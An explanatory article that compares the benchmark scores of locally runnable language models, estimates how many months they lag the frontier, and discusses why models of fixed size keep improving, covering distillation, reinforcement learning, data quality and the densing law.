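*The LLM Time Machine*, the enthusiast's page about a laptop with 128 GB of memory, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 49% for Qwen2.5 72B and 88% for Qwen3.6-27B. Their MMLU-Pro scores on the page are 71% and 86%.

The page presents its figures for Qwen3.6-27B as measurements on the laptop, but they match the model card after rounding, which suggests that they are the developer's full-precision scores. The figures for Qwen2.5 72B are plausible, since the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family has 70% and 47% in Epoch AI's table. The page lists a file size of 14 GB for Qwen3.6-27B, but the format it names would need about 17 GB.

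Qwen3.6-27B was also not clearly the best choice for that laptop, as the table shows.

| Date | Model | Memory at about 4 bits | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 44 GB | 71% | 49% |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 64 GB | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 75 GB | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 17 GB | 86.2% | 87.8% |

The 122-billion-parameter model scores half a point higher than Qwen3.6-27B on MMLU-Pro and about a point lower on GPQA Diamond. It is an MoE model with 10 billion active parameters, so it should generate text faster.

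On these exams, the best model that fits in 128 GB of memory has usually scored only slightly higher than the best one that fits on a 24 GB card. It led by one or two points in September 2024 and by about one point in February 2026. The exception was August 2025, when gpt-oss-120B led by six points on GPQA Diamond, though EXAONE 4.0 32B still beat it on MMLU-Pro.

In December 2026, Qwen4-35B-A3B had the highest AA Index score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. It scored 25, against 23 for the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.2-air. Someone with a 128 GB machine could therefore reasonably run the same model as someone with a gaming graphics card.

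The extra memory still helps with some work. 智东西 compares Qwen4 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger Alibaba model in the hundred-billion-parameter class. Qwen4 scores higher on DeepSWE (61.8% to 58.7%), but the larger model scores higher on FrontierCode-AA (27.1 to 16.1), which also tests changes to open-source projects. A 128 GB machine can also hold heavily compressed copies of still larger models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may do better than either.

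### A phone or an 8 GB laptop

A laptop with 8 GB of memory can hold about 5 GB of model weights alongside the operating system. The best MMLU-Pro score for models of roughly that size rose from 25% in October 2023 (Mistral 7B) to 41% in April 2024 (Llama 3 8B) and 48% in July 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B). In May 2025 it reached 74%, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Qwen3.5-9B, from early 2026, scores 82.5%, but it needs about 5.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, which leaves little space for a long context.

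Models small enough to run on a phone have improved just as fast. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro in August 2025, and Qwen3.5-4B reached 79.1% about half a year later. Qwen3.5-4B takes up about 2.5 GB at 4 bits, yet it scores higher on this test than Qwen2.5 72B, a 2024 model that needs 44 GB, and comes within two points of gpt-oss-120B.

Scores on a single exam are least reliable for models this small. Hunyuan 4B beat Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond by 61.1% to 57.5%, but trailed it by 19 points on the broader MMLU-Pro. The Qwen3.5 family shows a similar pattern when models of all its sizes are compared on the same two exams. SuperGPQA covers a wider range of specialist subjects than MMLU-Pro.

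| Model | Memory at about 4 bits | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 GB | 79.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.5 GB | 82.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 GB | 86.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 75 GB | 86.7% | 67.1% |

The largest model scores 7.6 points higher than the phone-sized model on MMLU-Pro and 14.2 points higher on SuperGPQA, so the MMLU-Pro scores understate how much specialist knowledge phone users lose by running the smaller model.

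## How far behind the frontier is the best local model?

On well-known public tests, the best model that runs on a 24 GB graphics card usually scores about as well as the best publicly available model did five to ten months earlier. On private tests, whose questions developers can't see, the lag is probably a year or more. The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in months or in test scores.

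### Two ways to measure the gap

Let F(t) be the highest score of any publicly available model at date t, open or closed. The score gap is F(t) − B(H, t), the number of points by which the best local model trails on that day. The time lag is the age of the local model's performance level:

lag(t) = t − (the first date on which F was at least B(H, t)).

The score gap equals the time lag multiplied by the frontier's average rate of improvement over that time. So if the frontier speeds up, the score gap can grow even while the lag shrinks, as in this invented example.

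| Date | Frontier | Best local model | Score gap | Frontier first reached the local score | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 points | January, year 1 | 12 months |
| January, year 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 points | September, year 2 | 4 months |

Between the two dates, the local model gained 30 points and the frontier gained 40, so the local model fell further behind in points. Its lag still dropped by two thirds because the frontier was improving faster by the second date. The frontier had taken a year to gain its last 10 points in the first row, but only four months to gain its last 20 in the second.

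The real frontier has sped up too. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI puts GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) at 159.4, a gain of 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of about 2.3 points a month since April. The scores come from different fits of the index, so these speeds are approximate. A six-month lag means a gap of about 7 points at the earlier speed and about 14 at the later one.

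The lag also grows by one day every day that nobody releases anything. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A model's lag is therefore shortest on its release day, and averaging over all days gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days.

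All these lags measure how long ago frontier models first reached the local model's level of performance, not how long its owner will have to wait for today's frontier performance.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI's August 2025 study of consumer graphics cards compared small open models with frontier models on four measures. For each measure, it selected the models that were the best in their group at release, then fitted one straight line to the small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores. The lag is the average time between the two lines. To estimate an interval for the speed of progress, Epoch AI refitted the lines to 500 random samples drawn with replacement from the data and took the middle 90% of the slopes. A logistic curve, which suits percentages better because it can't rise above 100, gave very similar results.

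A simpler check using Epoch AI's scores is to find the first frontier model that did at least as well as the best local model of summer 2025. The matching models are all OpenAI reasoning models.

| Measure | Average lag from trend lines | Best local model | First frontier model to match it | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | o1, 75% (December 2024) | 7.3 months |
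| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% | o1, 84% (December 2024) | 7.3 months |
| AA Index, 2025 version | 6.3 months | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, 53 | o3-mini, 55 (January 2025) | 5.9 months |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 12.4 months | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, 1,382 | o1, 1,398 (December 2024) | 7.8 months |

The two methods agree on the first three measures but differ by almost five months on Elo. Part of the difference comes from long waits between releases. Gemma 2 27B was 7.6 months behind when Google released it in June 2024, and no small model in the data had a higher Elo score until March 2025. By then the lag had grown to 16 months, and two releases within a week cut it to less than five months.

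The other part comes from the difference in slopes. Small models gained 125 Elo points a year and frontier models gained 80, so a 100-point gain took small models 9.6 months and frontier models 15. The lag therefore shrank by more than five months for every 100 points that both groups gained, and an average over the whole period overstates the lag at the end. This catching up may be exaggerated, because Epoch AI's data leaves out the larger local models of 2023.

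In August 2025, the gap between Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 and GPT-5 was 79 Elo points. By the Elo formula, visitors would have preferred GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI has since published several estimates for open models in general but none for those that run on consumer graphics cards, so estimating the local lag in 2026 means comparing individual scores. The table makes this comparison for two models that Alibaba released in February 2026. The frontier scores on the two exams come from the August 2025 study, and both ECI values come from a single fit in May 2026.

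| Measure | Local model | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3.5-27B, 85.5% | Grok 4, 87% (July 2025) | 7–8 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3.5-27B, 86.1% | Claude Opus 4, 87% (May 2025) | 9 months |
| ECI | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 144.9 | o3, 147.3 (April 2025) | 10 months |

Tiny differences in score can change these lags a lot, because the frontier rises in steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% on MMLU-Pro in March 2025. If Qwen3.5-27B had scored 86.0% instead of 86.1%, its lag would be 11 months. Qwen3.5-27B's exam scores come from its developer, which probably makes the lag look a little shorter than it was.

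The ECI estimate has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI gives Qwen3.5 35B-A3B an interval of 141.0 to 151.4, based on the version that Alibaba hosts on its own servers. GPT-5's score of 150.0 lies inside that interval, and if the two models were equally capable, the lag would be less than seven months. Qwen3.5-27B may also be stronger than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, as it often is on individual tests.

By August the lag was shorter, at least on the AA Index, where Qwen3.8-27B scored within one point of the much larger GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a slightly older version of the index and matched GLM-5.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March 2026. Qwen3.8-27B was therefore roughly five or six months behind when it came out.

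Based on that match with GPT-5.4, the lag had grown to nine months by 3 December. Qwen4-35B-A3B shortened it the next day, but it is unclear by how much because Artificial Analysis had replaced much of the index in the meantime.

### Open models of any size

The best open model on any hardware is closer to the frontier, with a lag of about three to four months in most estimates.

| Period | Scale | Lag | What the figure covers |
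|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months | Average over score levels |
| January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Average over days |
| June 2026 | AA Index, version 4.1 | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 at release |
| December 2026 | AA Progress Index | 3.1 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December |

For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI tracked the best closed score and the best open score over time and measured the time between them at each score level. The 90% interval for this lag runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The intervals are wide partly because the gap itself changed over time. For some weeks in 2024, the open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

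For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day of the year and looked for the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index, and it counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11.

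The rise from three months to four may be due to a change in method rather than open models falling further behind. The earlier method measured how long an open model took to reach each level. The later one also included the time between open releases, which makes the average longer.

The later estimates in the table use scores from Artificial Analysis. In yaroslavvb's data, 23 models set a record for open models, with lags from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months was near the short end of that range, yet it scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Raschka used the AA Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The best open model from a US company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

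### From closed to open, and from large to local

The best local model's gap to the frontier has two parts: how far the best open model trails the frontier, and how far the local model trails that open model. In late February 2026, the frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an ECI score of 156.6. The best open model in Epoch AI's data, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, had 148.2, and the local Qwen3.5 35B-A3B had 144.9. Most of the 11.7-point gap (8.4 points) was between Gemini and Kimi, and the other 3.3 points were between Kimi and Qwen.

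The lag of about ten months can be split in two ways, which give different results. The first is to compare the best models available at the time. The open model Kimi K2.5 performed at the level the frontier had reached 6.6 months earlier with GPT-5. The local model performed at the level of o3, which the frontier had reached 3.7 months before GPT-5. By this comparison, most of the lag is between closed and open models.

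The other way to split the lag is to follow one level of ability as it spreads. An open model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 of July 2025, reached the local model's level 3.3 months after OpenAI released o3, and the local model itself arrived 7.1 months later. By this measure, most of the lag comes from fitting the same ability into a smaller model, partly through distillation. This split helps in estimating how fast abilities reach home computers. The first is more useful for choosing between a home computer and a rented server today.

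The split also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, the best closed model scored 58 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which runs locally, has since scored 25. The closed model therefore leads Kimi by 12 points, and Kimi leads Qwen by 21, so on these harder tests the local model's smaller size accounts for more of the total gap than the closed model's lead over Kimi.

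### Public and private tests

Private benchmarks keep their questions out of training data and make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. If small open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, the lags above are too short.

In a spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, large open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Each lag was the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing a score threshold, with thresholds usually set 5 percentage points apart on each test. For example, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, and each crossing counted as a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis covered about 110 crossings. On both groups of tests, the lags were shortest around the release of R1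 and have been longer since.

Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which would make closed models look too good. All three tests of abstract reasoning were also private, so part of the longer lag could be due to the subject rather than the secrecy.

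The revision of the AA Index also suggests this. In version 5, tests with private questions or held-back answers make up 60% of the index, more than half for the first time. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the best closed and best open models widened from 3 points to 12. The gap widened much more for Qwen3.8-27B, the best local model at the time. On the old version, it scored only 8 points below Claude Fable 5's June score, but on the new version it is 38 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

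Secrecy can't explain all of that change, because the new tests are also harder and include more long tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, and that it is a mistake to measure all models in history with one fixed set of tests. A test that was once demanding can later hide a large difference between models.

Nobody has published the same public-private comparison for models that fit on a home computer. If their lag is about four months longer on private tests, as it is for large open models, the 7 to 10 months in early 2026 becomes 11 to 14. The true lag may be even longer, given Epoch AI's warning about benchmark tuning in small models.

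### Particular skills and long tasks

The lag on individual skills tends to be longer than the three or four months for overall ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from 60 photographs. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large difference in ability.

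The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag grows with the length of the task. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through over many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, a lag of about seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open models had caught up somewhat. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models.

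All these results are for models far too large to run on a home computer. A local model's lag on the same tasks is presumably longer, because it also trails the large open models.

Long tasks are hard for weaker models partly because errors add up. Suppose a task takes 150 steps, about the average number of tool calls in DeepSWE, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 86% of such tasks, while one that gets 99.5% right finishes 47%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the actual difference also depends on how well they do that.

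How consistent a model has to be therefore matters a great deal. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model from November 2025, that length was about an hour at a 50% success rate but only a quarter of an hour at 80%. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. An owner who wants to leave a local model working unattended should care more about the 80% figure, which average benchmark scores don't reveal.

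### Knowledge of facts

Small models are weakest at remembering facts. A model stores facts in its weights, and a small file holds fewer of them, however well the model reasons. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the AA Index, asks factual questions, adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. A negative score means the model lost more points than it gained. In a December 2026 article on MiniCPM5-15B, a 15-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, Artificial Analysis gives scores for three small models: −2 for MiniCPM5-15B, −6 for Qwen3.8-27B and −11 for the 36-billion-parameter K2 Horizon.

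The smallest of the three scored highest, even though larger models tend to have more knowledge. The score depends on both knowledge and how often a model guesses, so a model with less knowledge can score higher if it guesses less often.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports the two separately for a stronger model from the company that makes Inkling 2 Mini. Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher than its predecessor on the overall index. It rose from 5% to 46% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office automation, and from 5% to 25% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. Its accuracy on factual questions rose only from 32% to 34%, but it attempted 53% of the questions, down from 77%, so the share it got wrong fell from more than 40% to less than 20%.

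Better training thus made the model much better at tasks and more likely to decline questions it couldn't answer, but added little to its factual knowledge. If the same holds for models that fit on a 24 GB card, their overall scores can keep pace with the frontier while their factual recall falls further behind. The wide gap between small and large Qwen3.5 models on SuperGPQA, the exam in specialist subjects, fits this pattern.

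### When the lag matters less

A search tool can make up for much of the missing knowledge. Reading the results adds a moderate delay on a home computer. Qwen4-35B-A3B would take about 4 seconds to read 20,000 tokens of search results on an RTX 3090, at the speed InsiderLLM measured, or about 33 seconds with the experts in ordinary RAM. The model's greater caution also becomes more useful, because a model that detects gaps in its knowledge can search instead of guessing.

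Search works less well when the model doesn't realise there is something to look up. A model asked to check a contract may not search for a rule it has never come across. Searching the web also sends queries to someone else's server, which defeats the purpose for owners who run models at home to keep their data private. They can search their own files instead, but these may not contain the answer.

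Many people also don't need frontier ability. *Intelligence per Watt* found that local models already did at least as well as frontier models on most ordinary queries in 2025. Someone who wants help with letters or short scripts only needs a local model that is good enough for the job, and faster progress at the frontier doesn't make that model less useful. A programmer who wants to understand every change may even prefer a weaker model that does the routine work but needs close supervision.

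Open models can suddenly become more useful while their lag behind the frontier stays about the same. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, although it was famous for nearly catching up with the frontier. They considered the large open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue. Yet in Raschka's data, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Between those two releases, frontier models had also become useful for such work.

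The argument is weakest for work in which people compete. A security team that relies on a local model has to defend against attackers who may be using a frontier model, so the current score gap between the two models matters more than how good the local one is in absolute terms.

### Models that developers have not released

All these estimates compare local models with publicly available frontier models. Epoch AI notes that its estimates may understate the true gap because leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka gives the same warning about the 2026 figures.

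The measured lag can depend heavily on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B roughly matched o3 ten months after that release. The lag is 14 months if counted from the announcement, assuming that the announced version was as capable as the released one. OpenAI must also have had the model for some time before announcing it.

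Developers of open models also hold models back, but the published lags already include that delay. They run until the weights become public, which is the only date that matters to the owner of a fixed machine. Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October 2026, eight days before anyone could download it. Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small in November as a hosted model and promised to release the weights later. Measuring the gap between what open and closed developers can build would require knowing when they finished their models, and they rarely publish those dates.

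## Why do models of the same size keep getting better?

Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, have the same number of parameters and each take up about 17 GB at 4 bits. Gemma answered 36% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, and Qwen answered 89%. Since the file is no bigger, the improvement must come from the parameter values, how the model uses them, and how much text it writes before answering.

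Developers usually change all of these at once and publish few experiments that isolate one, so the causes are better known than their relative contributions.

### Training for longer

A model's prediction error, or loss, depends on both its size and the amount of text it learns from. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a standard formula:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing should raise N and D together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This balance is called compute-optimal. The owner of a home computer has different interests, because a larger N takes up memory every time the model runs, while a larger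 D costs the owner nothing. For local use, it pays to train a small model far beyond the compute-optimal point, which is known as overtraining.

Meta trained the largest version of its first LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter. It trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. With the constants from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which established the 20-token rule, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a compute-optimal model with about 60 billion. Training the smaller model takes 1.7 times as much computing. Epoch AI later refitted the formula to the same experiments. With its constants, the smaller model matches a compute-optimal model with about 33 billion parameters and takes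 5.5 times as much computing to train. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into higher test scores. Still, cutting memory use by a factor of four to seven would explain a large part of the progress up to 2024. Each further increase in training text helps less, because it shrinks only the second term of the formula.

### Better text to learn from

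Llama 3's training text was also cleaner than LLaMA's, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of better text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that most of the improvement in AI software may come from better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mixture of subjects carefully, and add synthetic text, written by other models for the tasks the new model should do well. Much of the evidence is indirect. For example, Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had more than a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025, which suggests that its customers find good data worth paying for.

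*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, estimates the effect by comparing two small models. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, an open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better-optimised software 2.5 and better data 8. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on selected educational material. The four factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses by an author who claims no experience of training language models. They still show how data could be the largest factor.

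Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known small models trained largely on synthetic text. Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, ten points more than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B from three months earlier. Neither model writes long reasoning. Both score about 70% on the broader MMLU-Pro. Matching a model twice its size is a clear gain, but Phi-4's lead on GPQA Diamond may partly reflect how closely its synthetic training text resembled that kind of question.

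### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is training a model on text written by a stronger model. The simplest form trains the small model, the student, to predict the answers that the large model, the teacher, wrote. A more informative form trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 60% to "sofa" and 35% to "couch", the student learns from one example that both words fit.

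Epoch AI describes an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of the computing used to train the teacher.

Among local models, the closest to a controlled comparison uses Qwen2.5 32B. Alibaba's finished version scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large reasoning model R1, and got 62%. The size and architecture were the same, so the 15-point difference comes from the later training and the longer answers that it taught the model to write. A group including Stanford University researchers then reached 63.6% with s1.1-32B, using only 1,000 questions with worked solutions from R1. So few examples can't have added much knowledge of science, and must mainly have taught the model to reason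 at length with what it had already learned.

DeepSeek also trained the same base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, that version scored 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled version scored 62.1%. On AIME, the mathematics competition, they scored 47.0% and 72.6%. Distillation likely did better because it provides a target for every token, while reinforcement learning often provides only one right-or-wrong grade for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

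Xiao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they compared small models with the larger ones they were made from, not with other models of the same size. Of five models that Meta, Google and Nvidia had made by distilling or pruning larger ones, only Gemma 2 9B had more ability per parameter than its original. An owner with limited memory needs a model that beats others of its size, and a small model can do that even if it has less ability per parameter than an original that doesn't fit. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that the developers trained these small models too little.

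### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to break problems into parts, check its work and start again after a mistake, and its answers get much longer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain". This is how many times more training computing OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. For early reasoning models, the gain was around tenfold on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME. A compute-optimal developer with ten times the computing would make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. So on tests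 like these, reasoning helped an owner about as much as tripling the model's size, without needing extra memory.

Training after the main phase can also improve a model with a conventional design. Nanbeige 4.1 3B, a laptop-sized model from February 2026, uses nearly the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. According to Raschka, most of its gain over its predecessor, Nanbeige 4 3B, came from additional fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning.

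Part of this progress came with longer answers, which make the owner wait. On GPQA Diamond, the one test considered here, that part was roughly 30% to 50% of the gain in the best local score up to August 2025. Reasoning models added 25.5 of the 56 points gained, or 46%, but some of them also had better base models. Phi-4, still the best model without long reasoning, was 16.5 points behind the record, which gives a second estimate of 29%. This may be too low, since Phi-4's training text included material from stronger models, and its score came close to the limit for direct answers at the time.

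Qwen3.8-27B loses ten points on the current Artificial Analysis index, half its score, when its owner turns reasoning off. At the lowest reasoning level, it loses only four.

Longer answers also raise the cost of testing, which a chart of scores alone doesn't show. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates this cost by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on a benchmark by the price per token. The price of reaching any given score fell quickly between April 2024 and October 2025, but the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and wrote more.

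### Architecture

Developers have also changed the design of mixture-of-experts models, which now tend to have more and smaller experts. Suppose each layer has 16 experts and the router picks 2 for each token. There are 120 possible pairs. If the developer cuts every expert into four and the router picks 8 of the 64 pieces, the total and active parameters stay the same, but there are 4.4 billion possible combinations. Each expert can specialise more narrowly, and the model can combine them more precisely. Raschka notes that Qwen3-Next has four times as many experts as Alibaba's earlier 235-billion-parameter model, although it is about a third of the size. But many small experts run less efficiently than a few large ones, which is why Arcee AI, an American company, chose somewhat coarser experts for Trinity Large.

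Controlled experiments suggest that such changes add up to a smaller gain than the pace of progress implies. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises tests at MIT FutureTech, a research group, in which most of the innovations combined made training less than ten times as efficient. Much larger gains came from a few changes that matter more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on those experiments and estimates a gain of two to three times from mixture-of-experts designs and less than 1.5 times from five smaller changes in total. Allowing for tricks that the experiments left out, it estimates that all the changes since the transformer have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year.

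These figures measure training efficiency, and the gains may be even smaller for an owner with limited memory. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation but still has to hold all its experts in memory. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and several recent refinements, yet its base model performs almost identically to the base model of GLM-4.5, an older design with 355 billion parameters.

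Hybrid and sparse attention save memory and time on long texts, which makes long reasoning and agent work practical on a home machine. Architecture therefore helps local owners benefit from better training, even where it adds little to a model's score by itself.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues, a team at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, combined all these causes in one measure, the ability a model has per parameter. They call it capability density:

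density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters.

The effective parameters are the number that a model from a standard reference family would need to get the same score. To find it, the team first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions and fitted the formula given above. These models were too weak to get meaningful scores, so the team used other, better-trained models to link loss to score with an S-shaped curve:

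score = d + c / (1 + e^(γ(loss − l))).

Here d is roughly the score from guessing, c is the range between guessing and the best possible score, l is the loss at the middle of the curve, and γ is its steepness. The calculation then runs backwards, from a new model's score to a loss, and from that loss to the number of parameters a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need. For example, MiniCPM-3-4B has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so a reference model would need about 12 billion parameters to match it. The first LLaMA, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1.

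The team measured 29 open base models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached so far. Density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the published version of November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

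If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score shrinks by a factor of 2^(t/3.5) in t months, or 3.3 times in six months and 10.8 times in twelve. A new model should match today's best 27-billion-parameter model with 8.2 billion parameters in six months and with 2.5 billion in a year. Someone with a fixed machine would more likely keep the same size and use a more capable model. A 27-billion-parameter model released in a year should do as well as a 290-billion-parameter model built to today's best standard.

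### Testing the prediction

The table compares the predicted shrinkage with pairs of models that have similar scores. The first pair comes from Xiao and colleagues, and the others use scores from earlier sections.

| Test | Earlier, larger model | Later, smaller model | Months apart | Actual shrinkage | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests | Mistral 7B | MiniCPM 2.4B | 4 | 2.9× | 2.2× |
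| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 72B, 71% | Qwen3 8B trained on R1's outputs, 74% | 8 | 9× | 4.9× |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% | Qwen3.5-9B, 82.5% | about 7 | 3.6× | 4× |
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 15B, 57.5% | Hunyuan 4B, 61.1% | 8 | 3.8× | 4.9× |
| AA Index, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 753B, 51 | Qwen3.8-27B, 52 | 2 | 28× | 1.5× |

Three of the five pairs are close to the prediction, and two shrank much faster. But the pairs aren't a random sample, because the table leaves out models that failed to match a larger predecessor. The densing law also describes base models, while four of the pairs are finished models, some with long reasoning. The table shows that models have shrunk this fast, including after the period the team studied, but it can't confirm a doubling time of 3.5 months.

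Comparisons depend heavily on the choice of test. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, Hunyuan 4B is still far behind Phi-4. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its total size is a poor comparison for a dense model's. A factor of 28 in two months reflects the index, which Artificial Analysis has since revised, more than it reflects the two models.

Contamination is another problem. Xiao and colleagues studied base models partly to avoid it, because later training often includes examples that resemble the tests. They acknowledge that many developers now mix such examples into the main training too, and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. If this has become more common over time, density has grown more slowly than the law implies.

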